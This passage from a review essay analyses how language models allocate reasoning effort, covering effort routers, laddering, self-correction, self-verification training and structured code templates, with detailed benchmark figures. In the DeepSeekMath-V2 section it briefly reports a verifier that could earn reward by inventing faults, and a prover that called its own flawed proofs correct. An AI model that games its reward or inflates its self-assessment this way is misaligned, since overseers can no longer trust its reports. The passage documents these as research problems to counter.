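This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that effort works more like a multiplier, increasing token use on easy tasks too. Part of the explanation is probably that there is almost nothing more to reason about in a two-digit sum. On the harder questions of GPQA and MMLU-Pro, Carlon and colleagues found that high-effort gpt-oss runs were often still reasoning when lower-effort runs had finished. Hu and Wang's correlations can't show whether effort acts as a multiplier, because they were computed on logarithms and would not change if high effort doubled the length of every trace.

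For the same reason, a high correlation doesn't mean that a model reasons for the right length of time. A model can write more tokens on harder questions and still write too many on easy ones. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b wrote an average of 1,400 reasoning tokens on MATH-500 and 8,210 on AIME, which is harder. Yet 45% of its MATH-500 tokens came after the point where stopping would have given the best measured accuracy.

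### Choosing before the model starts

Allocating compute by difficulty predates effort settings. In 2024, Snell and colleagues argued that the best way to use extra test-time compute depends on how hard a question is for the model, so a fixed amount of compute gives better results when it is divided among questions according to difficulty. A system that does this before the model starts has to estimate difficulty from the question alone.

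When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT sent each message either to a fast model without reasoning or to a reasoning model. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the message, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard", and it learned from users' behaviour.

Users complained within days. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI fixed routing bugs and brought back an older model for paying users. OpenAI also added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes alongside "Auto", though its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected most users to prefer Auto, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

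In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for users on its Free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. The release note, as quoted by Gizmodo, said this was "To maximize choice". *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a summary of a WIRED report, says instead that the router had hurt daily user numbers because people preferred a quick answer to a better one, although it had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months. Subscribers to the more expensive plans kept the router, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still described an auto-switching system in 2026. By September 2026, release notes from OpenAI (2026) also referred to controls that let users choose the model and the reasoning effort themselves.

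The rollback is evidence about users' patience, but it doesn't show whether the router picked the right questions for more reasoning. OpenAI does not appear to have published accuracy figures that would show this.

Sun and colleagues tested self-routing, in which a model chooses the effort level for a task. They give the model the task description and the available levels, tell it that extra reasoning takes time and money, and ask for the lowest level that will still solve the task. The model must name a level without explaining its choice or starting the task. Each selection call costs less than half a cent on average.

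On Terminal-Bench, self-routing was not consistently cheaper or more successful than assigning effort levels at random. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Kimi K3 solved 79.5% of the tasks with either method, and self-routing was 3.1% cheaper.

A task description may not show how much effort the task needs. The algebra problem from the first section is one short equation, and its three false roots appear only after squaring. A software bug can likewise look trivial until the first fix fails. The test also gave the models little help. They were running at low effort (high for GLM-5.2) when they chose, and they had no record of how earlier tasks had gone at each level. A router trained on such records might do better.

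For comparison, Sun and colleagues calculated the results of an oracle router, which picks the cheapest effort level that succeeded on each task, or the cheapest overall if all failed. Nobody can use it in practice because it needs to know the outcomes in advance. They treat the gap between the oracle and real methods as a sign of how much those methods could gain from allocating effort better.

That gap is partly due to chance, because the agents ran only once per task at each level. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task at each of four effort levels. Effort then makes no difference, so no real router can do better than 50%. The oracle still finds at least one success 94% of the time, because it chooses after seeing the results. To measure the value of predicting difficulty, an oracle should choose effort levels using one set of runs and be scored on another.

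### Deciding while the model reasons

Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that, with adaptive thinking, Claude judges how complex each request is, then decides whether to reason first and for how long. The effort setting influences this decision but doesn't determine it. At low effort, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, and even max effort doesn't guarantee a reasoning trace on every request.

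An agent makes many such decisions in one task. The first request after a new instruction usually gets most of the reasoning, and later requests that only process a tool's result may get none. Claude can also reason between tool calls, so it can respond to a failed test that no router could have predicted. Anthropic also says that reasoning per request tends to decrease as a conversation gets longer.

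Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, adjusts its reasoning only coarsely. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the model reasons before almost every reply at high effort and above, even when replying to a greeting. Telling it to answer directly did not stop this at medium effort or above. The guide recommends lowering the effort level for easy turns, which leaves part of the decision to the user. But at low and medium effort, Fable 5.2 more often stops before finishing a long task.

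Changing the effort level during a conversation can also be expensive. The level is part of the prompt, so changing it can invalidate the cached text. In Anthropic's example, switching from medium to low effort forced the system to process 3,546 cached tokens again. At Claude Fable 5.1's prices, reading a 200,000-token history costs 5 cents from the cache and about $2 without it. The difference could easily exceed the saving from shorter reasoning. On some models, Anthropic lets users set the effort for individual messages, which leaves the cache intact.

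These guides describe how adaptive thinking behaves but give no scores comparing it with a fixed amount of reasoning, so its effect on accuracy and cost is unclear to outsiders.

Researchers can study stopping decisions more directly on open-weight models. Guan and colleagues used the truncation measurements described earlier to calculate how well three kinds of rule could do with perfect hindsight. Complete traces gave the right answer 72.3% of the time.

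| Rule | What it chooses | Share of tokens needed to match complete traces | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Full reasoning or none, for each question | 71.4% | About 73% |
| Token budget | One limit for each question | 35.0% | About 76% |
| Early exit | A stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | About 81% |

The order of routing, budgets and early exit follows from their definitions, so the useful finding is the size of the gaps between them. A budget can be zero or unlimited, so it can reproduce any routing decision, and early exit can reproduce any budget. Routing gains little because these models rarely do well without reasoning. With no reasoning trace, they averaged 69% on MATH-500 but only 13% on AIME.

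The early-exit figures are too optimistic, because the 81% is the 72.3% for complete traces plus the 9.0-point accuracy loss that noise had inflated. The routing and budget figures are more reliable.

Guan and colleagues then adapted one published method of each kind to their data:

- ThinkSwitcher, a router, predicts from the question how accurate the model will be with and without reasoning, and turns reasoning on when the predicted gain is large enough.
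- Predictive Scheduling predicts how many tokens a question needs and sets that number, scaled up or down, as the limit.
- ThinkBrake watches the model's next-token probabilities at the end of each step. It stops the trace when the marker that ends the reasoning is nearly as likely as the most likely alternative.

All three fell short of the hindsight limit for their kind of rule, as expected, since a real method can't know which answers are correct. The 14.2% therefore doesn't show how much a user could save today. The token counts for the three adapted methods also exclude the computation needed for each signal.

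### Allocating computation step by step

A separate model can score each step as the first model writes it. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) used a process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps of mathematical reasoning, to give each step a score from 0 to 1. They tested two small models without reasoning training, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

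For each problem, the model is prompted to make a plan, select tools such as a numerical check, and choose a search strategy. It can write several complete solutions and keep the best, extend several partial solutions while dropping those with low scores, or try a few steps ahead before choosing the next one. The process runs ten times, and the final answer comes from the solution with the highest average step score.

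| Method | Llama on MATH-500 | Qwen on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 43.8% | 71.2% |
| Ten ordinary runs, highest-scoring solution | 44.6% | 72.0% |
| One adaptive run | 47.2% | 74.2% |
| Ten adaptive runs, highest-scoring solution | 65.4% | 81.4% |

The gains over one ordinary run are far too large to be chance, but it is much less clear whether they come from adapting the strategy to each problem. When Bilal and colleagues used the same settings on every problem, Qwen also reached 81.4%, in one case by writing five ordinary solutions and keeping the highest-scoring one. With ten solutions, it scored 81.2%. The ten-solution setup looks almost identical to the "ten ordinary runs" in the table, which scored 72.0%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

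The claim that the adaptive method uses computation more efficiently has a related weakness. Bilal and colleagues compare the method's computation with that of a fixed setup that runs ten rounds of ten solutions each. The setup with five solutions is a fairer comparison because it reached the same accuracy with less computation.

With the adaptive method, Llama solved three AIME 2024 problems instead of one, and Qwen solved four instead of two. These are single runs on 30 problems, and the models could write at most 1,024 tokens per solution, far fewer than a reasoning model typically uses on AIME. On MATH-500, the gains were weaker on the hardest of the five difficulty levels, where the step scores were less reliable.

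Averaging the scores can also hide a fatal mistake. If nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the average is 0.865, which is higher than that of a solution whose ten steps all score 0.85. A solution can also reach a wrong answer even when every step is valid. On the algebra problem, squaring twice and adding up the roots of the quartic are both correct operations, but the answer is wrong because the solution leaves out a step.

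### Escalating after a failed attempt

Laddering chooses the effort level using the most informative signal, the outcome of a finished attempt. The model first tries the task at low effort, and an external check tests the result. The model tries again at high effort only if the result fails.

Let c be the average cost of a low-effort attempt, C the average cost of a high-effort one, and p the low-effort success rate. Laddering always pays c, and pays C on the share 1 − p of tasks that fail, so its average cost is

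c + (1 − p) × C.

This is less than C whenever p > c/C. If a low-effort attempt costs $0.30 and a high-effort one $1.20, laddering is cheaper when low effort solves more than 25% of tasks. At a success rate of 60%, laddering costs $0.30 + 0.4 × $1.20 = $0.78 per task on average, a saving of 35%. At 20%, it costs $1.26, or 5% more than going straight to high effort.

The formula assumes that a high-effort attempt costs the same on every task, but the tasks that fail at low effort are often the long and expensive ones. Suppose high effort costs $0.60 on the tasks that low effort solves and $2.10 on the rest. The average is still $1.20, but laddering now costs $0.30 + 0.4 × $2.10 = $1.14, and the saving shrinks to 5%. In the condition above, C should therefore be the high-effort cost of the tasks that low effort solves, since laddering avoids only those high-effort runs. The required success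 rate in this example is 50%.

Sun and colleagues calculated the results of laddering from runs they had already recorded. Each model started at its lowest effort level with reasoning on and retried at the highest level tested. Compared with always using that highest level, laddering produced a median saving across the eight models of 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. It lowered costs for every model on AIME and GPQA, and for seven of the eight on SWE-Bench Pro.

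Four of the eight models cost more with laddering on Terminal-Bench. The last column adds the cost of the user's waiting time at the average US wage.

| Model on Terminal-Bench | Solved at the starting level | Change in API cost | Change including waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 77.5% | −30.5% | −19.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 76.4% | −17.4% | −26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.3% | −8.7% | −18.1% |
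| GPT-5.6-terra | 65.2% | −4.8% | −19.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.4% | +8.2% | −5.1% |
| Inkling | 31.5% | +11.5% | +7.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.9% | +38.8% | +20.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2% | +88.3% | +54.2% |

The saving from trying low effort first depends on how much less that attempt costs, as well as how often it succeeds. GLM-5.2 solved almost as many tasks on the first attempt as GPT-5.6-sol but became much more expensive, partly because its lowest level is already called "high". For DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cost increase of 88.3% is possible only if a low-effort attempt costs at least 88% as much as one at max effort.

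### A fair test of laddering

Sun and colleagues report that laddering matched or improved on the success rate of the highest effort level for every model and benchmark. Their scoring method guaranteed this, because it counted a task as solved if either the recorded low-effort run or the recorded high-effort run had solved it. GPT-5.6-sol's rise from 83.0% to 88.6% on Terminal-Bench comes from five tasks that it solved at low effort and failed at xhigh. Chance alone can produce that many, as explained in the section on lost tasks.

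Unlike fixed high effort, laddering also got a second attempt and a check of whether the first had failed. On AIME and GPQA, that check was the answer key, which users don't have for their own questions. The savings of 25.3% and 41.5% therefore apply only to similar problems that can be reliably checked another way, such as with a proof checker. On the software benchmarks, the checks were the official tests that decide the score, which a user with a new bug would not have.

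A fair baseline gives high-effort runs the same check and second attempt. Sun and colleagues include this comparison in an appendix, using the DeepSWE runs from their analysis of lost tasks. GLM-5.2 starts at high and has a top level of max, while the top level for the other models is xhigh. Each cell shows the share of tasks solved and the average API cost per task.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then top | Top, then top | Extra cost per extra task solved |
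|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 | $9 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 | $73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 | $127 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 | $16 |

Against this baseline, laddering no longer matches high effort, solving fewer tasks with every model, though it costs 10% to 38% less. The last column shows the extra cost of making both attempts at the top level, per extra task solved. For GPT-5.6-sol, starting at the top level is worthwhile only if another solved task is worth more than about $73. For GPT-5.6-luna, the threshold is less than a dollar. Low effort almost never succeeds with that model, so laddering gives it little more than a single attempt at xhigh.

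Another fair comparison is with the best fixed level, which may not be the highest. GPT-5.6-sol solved more Terminal-Bench tasks at high than at xhigh, so a user who had compared the levels beforehand would not have chosen xhigh.

### When the check accepts wrong answers

Most checks available outside a benchmark are imperfect. On the algebra problem, a check that solves the original equation numerically with a = 3 finds the single root x = 1, rejects the answer 0 and triggers the high-effort attempt. A weaker check that only confirms that the four roots satisfy the quartic would accept the wrong answer, and the model would not try again.

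Suppose low effort solves 60% of tasks. High effort solves half of the remaining tasks but loses 5% of those that low effort solved, for a total of 77%. With a perfect check, laddering solves 60% + 20% = 80%. If the check accepts a fraction f of the wrong answers, those tasks never reach the second attempt, and the total becomes

60% + (1 − f) × 20%.

At f = 0.2, laddering solves 76%, slightly less than high effort alone. The break-even point is f = 0.15, the share of tasks that high effort loses (3%) divided by the share it gains (20%). The more higher effort helps, the more reliable the check has to be.

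With the costs from the first example, a check that accepts a fifth of the wrong answers lowers the average cost from $0.78 to $0.68, because fewer tasks go on to the second attempt. A team that tracks only its spending and the share of results that pass the check would see an improvement and miss the errors. To detect them, it would have to inspect a random sample of the accepted answers.

Checks that reject correct answers send solved tasks to high effort, which costs more and can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Checking may also be expensive. If a person spends 15 minutes reviewing each result, at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, a second review costs $8.39. When 40% of tasks need one, that adds an average of $3.35 per task, eight times the $0.42 that laddering saved.

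## Having the model check its own answers

Laddering needs an external check, which many tasks don't have. The alternative is self-verification, in which the model judges its own answer without the correct answer or an outside test. A user can use that judgement to have the model revise the answer, to choose among several answers, or to decide when to stop or give no answer.

When a model checks its own answer, it can repeat the original mistake. For example, if it left out a step in an algebra problem and only rereads its working, it may not notice the omission and may approve the wrong answer.

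### Revising one answer

In 2023, a common way to get a model to correct itself was to have it answer a question, review its answer and answer again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this lowered scores. On 200 questions from GSM8K, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

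Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop the revisions once the answer was right. With the same help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Replacing the revisions with random guesses would raise the score almost as much, to 87.9%. Each question has five options, so up to two guesses among the four remaining options would correct half of the wrong answers.

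Without an answer key, revision helps only if it repairs more answers than it breaks. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the formula

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × b,

where A is the accuracy before revision, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and b is the share of right answers that it breaks. The table uses r = 20% and b = 3%.

| Accuracy before | Repaired, in points | Broken, in points | Change | Repair rate needed to break even |
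|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | 1.5 | +8.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 6.0 | 2.1 | +3.9 | 7% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 2.7 | −0.7 | 27% |
| 95% | 1.0 | 2.85 | −1.85 | 57% |

A more accurate model has fewer errors to repair and more right answers to lose. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) describes parallel work by Liu and Meng that extends this to repeated revision. If the model repairs wrong answers at a constant rate r and loses right ones at a constant rate b, accuracy approaches r/(r + b), which is 87% here, whether the model starts at 50% or 90%. In practice, the errors that survive one revision are probably harder to repair. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that revisions after the first added almost nothing.

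Zhang had 29 open-weight models revise their answers. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Zhang also tried five revision instructions on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. Pressing the models harder to change their answers added more changes from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

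One of the largest gains was on GSM8K, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, correcting 381 wrong answers and changing 44 correct ones to wrong. But the same model solved 43.8% of MATH-500, a harder set, in one ordinary run in the previous section's tests of adaptive computation. Something in Zhang's set-up, such as a short token limit, probably prevented the model from working out its first answers properly. Huang and colleagues had found a similar problem in an earlier study of a writing task, where revision raised the score from 44% to 67%. With a clearer initial prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and revision lowered it to 75.1%.

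Models also struggle to correct known errors. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* told five models whether each of their answers to four-option questions was right. Most corrected less than a third of their wrong answers, which is worse than guessing among the other three options. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. A Claude model detected just 10% of its errors but corrected 60.8% when prompted repeatedly, which suggests that it was solving the problems again rather than finding its mistakes.

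Newer models give mixed results. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) reports that a second round of revision by o3-mini, an early reasoning model, repaired two AIME 2025 problems and broke two others. *SIRIS* (2026) asked current models whether a simulator error changed the conclusion of a computer systems study, then had them review their answers. GPT-5.6-sol corrected 31 answers and introduced 10 new errors. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur less than twice in a thousand tries. GPT-5.6-terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of only two.

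### Revising answers or drawing new ones

Revision takes extra model calls, so a fair test gives the method without revision the same amount of computation. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, had four small models write eight solutions to each problem, put each solution through four rounds of revision, and took a majority vote. For three of the models, this scored 2.6 to 6.6 points higher on MATH-500 than a majority vote among eight unrevised solutions. For the fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy rose from 29.4% to 58.0%.

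However, each round of revision takes three calls: one to continue or rewrite the solution, one to criticise it and one to correct it. Eight solutions with four rounds each take 104 calls, compared with eight for the plain vote, so the comparison doesn't show whether revision beats a vote among 104 fresh solutions.

The criticism step also contributed little. When Bilal and colleagues removed it and kept the rewriting, Qwen2.5-1.5B still scored 55.6%, so only 2.4 points of the 28.6-point gain depended on the model explicitly checking its work.

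### Training a model to check

The models that Huang and colleagues tested had no reasoning training. Reasoning models often check their work before they give a first answer, but training usually rewards them for correct final answers, whether or not they can recognise wrong ones.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained models directly to check their own answers. The models wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program compared the answers with the correct ones. The models then judged a balanced set of right and wrong solutions and were rewarded for each correct judgment. They were not rewarded for solving the problems, but they got better at solving them too. After 1,000 training steps, they did about as well on six mathematics benchmarks as models trained only to solve problems, and used fewer tokens.

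| Model | Trained to solve: accuracy | Tokens per answer | Trained to check: accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 |

The averages don't show that some scores fell. The 7B model trained to check answers scored 11.7% on AIME 2025 instead of 18.1%, although it did better on AIME 2024 and MATH-500. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the 7B model its best average, 40.3%, but took extra computation.

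The researchers also argue that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check solutions. This was true of the two smaller models when they judged another model's work. But the largest model, with 7B parameters, judged 68.8% of solutions correctly after being trained to solve problems and 69.5% after being trained to check solutions, so the difference may disappear in larger models. Even the 7B model is very small by current standards, and all of the tasks were mathematical.

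### Choosing among several answers

A checker helps choose answers only if it accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and the checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it accepts 63 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 84% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, 70% of the accepted answers would be right, whatever that rate was.

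In this example, a user who draws new answers until the checker accepts one needs an average of 1.33 answers and 1.33 checks. If all the wrong answers agree, a majority vote needs five answers to reach the same 84%. Checking is then cheaper as long as one check costs less than 2.75 times as much as one answer.

The checker can also find a right answer that most attempts miss. If only 10% of answers to a question are right and the wrong ones agree, a vote will almost always choose the wrong answer, but 20% of the answers that the same checker accepts will be right. These figures hold only if the checker is equally reliable on every question. A model that has misunderstood a problem may accept all of its wrong answers and reject the right one.

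Chen, Wang and colleagues tested this use by adding the 1.5B model's own checks to a majority vote.

| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| Trained to solve | 0.0 | −1.2 | +0.2 | −2.2 |
| Trained to check | +3.4 | +1.2 | +1.4 | 0.0 |

The figures are changes in percentage points. Only the model trained to check answers improved consistently, and its gains were small, at one problem on AIME and six on MATH-500. The plain vote was not given extra answers to match the tokens used for checking, so the results don't show that checking was the better use of those tokens.

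### Stopping when the model is confident

Self-checks can also control how long a model keeps revising. In *SVR* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026), a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model gives a solution, a verdict on it and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It stops if the verdict is "correct" and the confidence is at least 0.85. Otherwise it revises the solution, with a limit of ten turns.

Training rewards correct solutions and accurate confidence. One part of the reward is 1 − (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.9 gives 0.99 if the answer is right and 0.19 if it is wrong. This part of the reward is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the actual chance of being right. The model also receives a separate penalty for calling a wrong answer correct, and this penalty grows with the stated confidence.

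The stopping rule made a large difference. On GSM8K, the model found the right answer in at least one of ten turns on 92.5% of questions, but its tenth-turn answer was right on only 73.6%. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the same model scored at most 45.0% when it had to stop at the same turn on every question, and 56.3% when it chose when to stop.

The researchers also compared SVR with majority voting, counting both input and output tokens.

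| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among five answers | 52.9% | 8,800 |
| Vote among ten answers | 56.4% | 17,500 |
| SVR | 56.3% | 8,560 |

This is one of the few tests that compare self-checking with repeated attempts using nearly equal compute, and SVR leads by 3.4 points. However, the answers used for voting came from a different model, trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, so some of SVR's lead may come from better solutions rather than better decisions about when to stop. Voting among answers from the SVR model would separate the two effects.

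The model was also overconfident. It stopped before the tenth turn on 86.3% of questions, and on 29.9% of all questions it stopped early with a wrong answer. So only about 65% of the answers it accepted early were right, although the rule required a confidence of at least 0.85.

These figures also imply that questions that used all ten turns almost never ended with a right answer, because early stops account for the entire 56.3%, allowing for rounding. They made up 13.7% of questions but used 46% of all turns. A limit below ten would save some of that computation, and a user could discard the answer when the model doesn't stop early.

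### Checking during training instead of at test time

A developer can also use self-checks to select training data, which moves the cost of checking from each new question to a single training run. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, compared these options with three Qwen3 models. Each model wrote eight solutions to questions without known answers, then put every solution through three kinds of check:

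- The model infers the question from the solution and compares it with the original.
- It looks for errors of fact or logic.
- It judges whether the answer is correct.

The model ran each check five times and kept only the solutions that passed every time. Lee and Liang then trained it on those solutions. For comparison, they ran the same procedure on the original model at test time, using up to 168 calls per problem.

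| Model | Benchmark | Original, 1 call | Trained on checked solutions, 1 call | Checking at test time, up to 168 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | AIME 2026 | 9.7% | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 6.7% | 10.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2026 | 59.3% | 69.3% | 68.0% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 39.3% | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2026 | 62.0% | 64.7% | 67.7% |
| | HMMT 2025 | 42.3% | 48.7% | 47.0% |

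The two uses of checking performed about equally well. Most of the differences between the last two columns are smaller than one problem on a 30-problem contest. After training, however, each new answer takes only one call. The mathematics training set had 53,125 questions, so generating and checking solutions could take as many calls as test-time checking on 53,125 new problems, and the training itself takes further compute. Training therefore makes more sense for a model that will answer many questions.

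The table doesn't include a majority vote, so it can't show whether it's better to use 168 calls for checks or for more answers. The checks improved the training data. Training the 4B model on unfiltered solutions to programming problems made it worse, while training it on filtered solutions raised its LiveCodeBench scores by about 4 points. Its GPQA Diamond score rose from 50.8% to 60.4%, so the benefit extends beyond mathematics, at least to questions with definite answers.

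### Declining to answer

When a wrong answer is worse than no answer, a model can use its check to decide whether to answer. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tested this on GPQA Diamond. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an answer and defended it with three to five separate claims. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned the weakest claim and accepted or rejected the defence. The system gave an answer only if Haiku accepted the defence and Sonnet had not changed its answer. In a cheaper version, closer to self-verification, Sonnet took both roles in one call.

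| Method | Calls | Questions answered | Right when answered | Right when withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet checks itself | 1 | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% |
| Haiku checks Sonnet | About 3 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| Haiku must ask at least one question | About 6 | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| Sonnet answers eight times and all answers agree | 8 | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% |

Sonnet's self-check withheld about 51 right answers and 22 wrong ones. If a withheld answer is worth nothing, the check helps only when a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. With Haiku as the basic checker, the threshold is about 1.1, because nearly half the withheld answers were wrong.

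Asking Sonnet eight times was more reliable than either version of the Haiku check, but it took more calls. Sedoc and colleagues did not test requiring agreement among three or six answers, which would make the number of calls more comparable. Agreement and checking catch partly different errors. The stricter Haiku check and the eight-answer test both approved 107 questions, or 54% of the set, and 96.3% of those answers were right.

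On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonnet's answers were right less often when Haiku accepted them (15.2%) than when it didn't (22.3%). Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku accepted answers to the hardest questions because it knew too little to challenge them. When GPT-5.5 answered and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked, acceptance was again a useful signal, with 59.0% of accepted answers right compared with 31.0% of the rest. However, a user who trusted every accepted answer would still be wrong 41% of the time.

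### Checking proofs

Most of these methods depend on short answers that a program can check, at least during training. A proof has no such answer, and a correct conclusion can follow from a faulty argument. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to find the faults itself.

The researchers first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatal errors. The verifier earned a higher reward the closer its score was to the mathematician's. It could therefore earn a high reward by giving a bad proof the right score while reporting faults that did not exist. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second checker to judge whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. Adding this judgement to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of its reports from 0.85 to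 0.96, as measured by the second checker, without making its scores less accurate.

The model that writes the proofs had a similar weakness. When it had to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers changed its reward to

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its own criticism.

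The model gets the full reward of 1 only if its proof is correct and its assessment of the proof is accurate. For a worthless proof, it gets 0.24 if it admits the faults and describes them properly, but nothing if it calls the proof perfect. For a proof that deserves 0.5, it gets up to 0.62 with an honest assessment and at most 0.50 if it claims the proof is perfect.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then used the reported faults to write new versions of the best proofs, and repeated this until one proof passed all 64 checks or it had done 16 rounds. Each round could produce 512 new proofs. If each new proof was also checked 64 times, a full 16-round search would take about half a million checks per problem.

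With this search, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's own grading.

Repeating a check helps when the model sometimes notices a flaw and sometimes misses it, but not when the model never recognises that kind of flaw. If one check has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent checks will find it 99.9% of the time. False alarms accumulate too. If each check wrongly rejects a correct proof 1% of the time, only 53% of correct proofs will pass all 64.

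More attempts can't replace checking here, because a proof has no short answer to vote on, so someone or something has to choose one. The researchers ran 32 separate attempts at each of 31 shortlisted Olympiad problems. The proofs that the model itself scored highest were considerably better than the average one, though DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs. A user can avoid self-verification by having a model write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, whose software checks every step.

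The same training could in principle work for essays or business plans, but experts would have to agree on what counts as a fault. They may disagree about whether an argument is persuasive or a plan is too risky, and a model trained on their scores could learn to satisfy the scoring guide without improving the work. Even on software tasks with definite tests, agents that checked their work more at high effort still sometimes missed what the tests required.

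Before relying on a model's verdicts for such work, a team could have people judge a sample and compare their verdicts with the model's. If people approve 80 of 100 pieces, and the model approves 76 of those 80 and 18 of the other 20, then people approved about 81% of the pieces the model approved, barely more than the 80% they approved in the whole sample.

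## Structured reasoning, repeated attempts and teams of agents

Structured reasoning prescribes a form for the model's reasoning trace, such as a plan before the solution, stated premises with evidence for each step, a short draft or a tree of options. This is meant to keep the model from leaving out steps. For the algebra problem, a template could make the model list every root and record whether it satisfies the original equation.

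Yao and colleagues introduced Tree of Thoughts, an early example of structured reasoning, in 2023. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as widening the search over intermediate steps and letting the model look ahead and backtrack. Reasoning models now often backtrack without such help, so it is less clear what a prescribed structure adds.

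### Templates for reasoning about code

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked agents whether two changes to a code repository would pass and fail the same tests. The agents could read the repository but not run its code. A standard prompt left the form of the reasoning open. A "semi-formal" template required the agent to state what each change does and trace each test through the code under both changes before drawing a conclusion.

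In one case, the agent compared two changes to the web framework Django that were both meant to print two-digit years. One of them called a function named "format". With the standard prompt, the agent assumed that this was Python's built-in function and judged the changes equivalent. With the template, it looked the function up and found that Django's file defined its own version, which takes a date and crashes when given a number.

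| Task | Model | Standard prompt | Template | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes, 170 difficult pairs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% | 10.1 → 28.2 |
| Comparing a change with the official fix, 200 pairs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% | 19.7 → 37.8 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% | 20.7 → 43.2 |
| Answering 15 questions about code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% | 10.8 → 19.7 |
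| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% | 17.6 → 25.3 |
| Locating 90 bugs, five guesses each | Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% | Not given |
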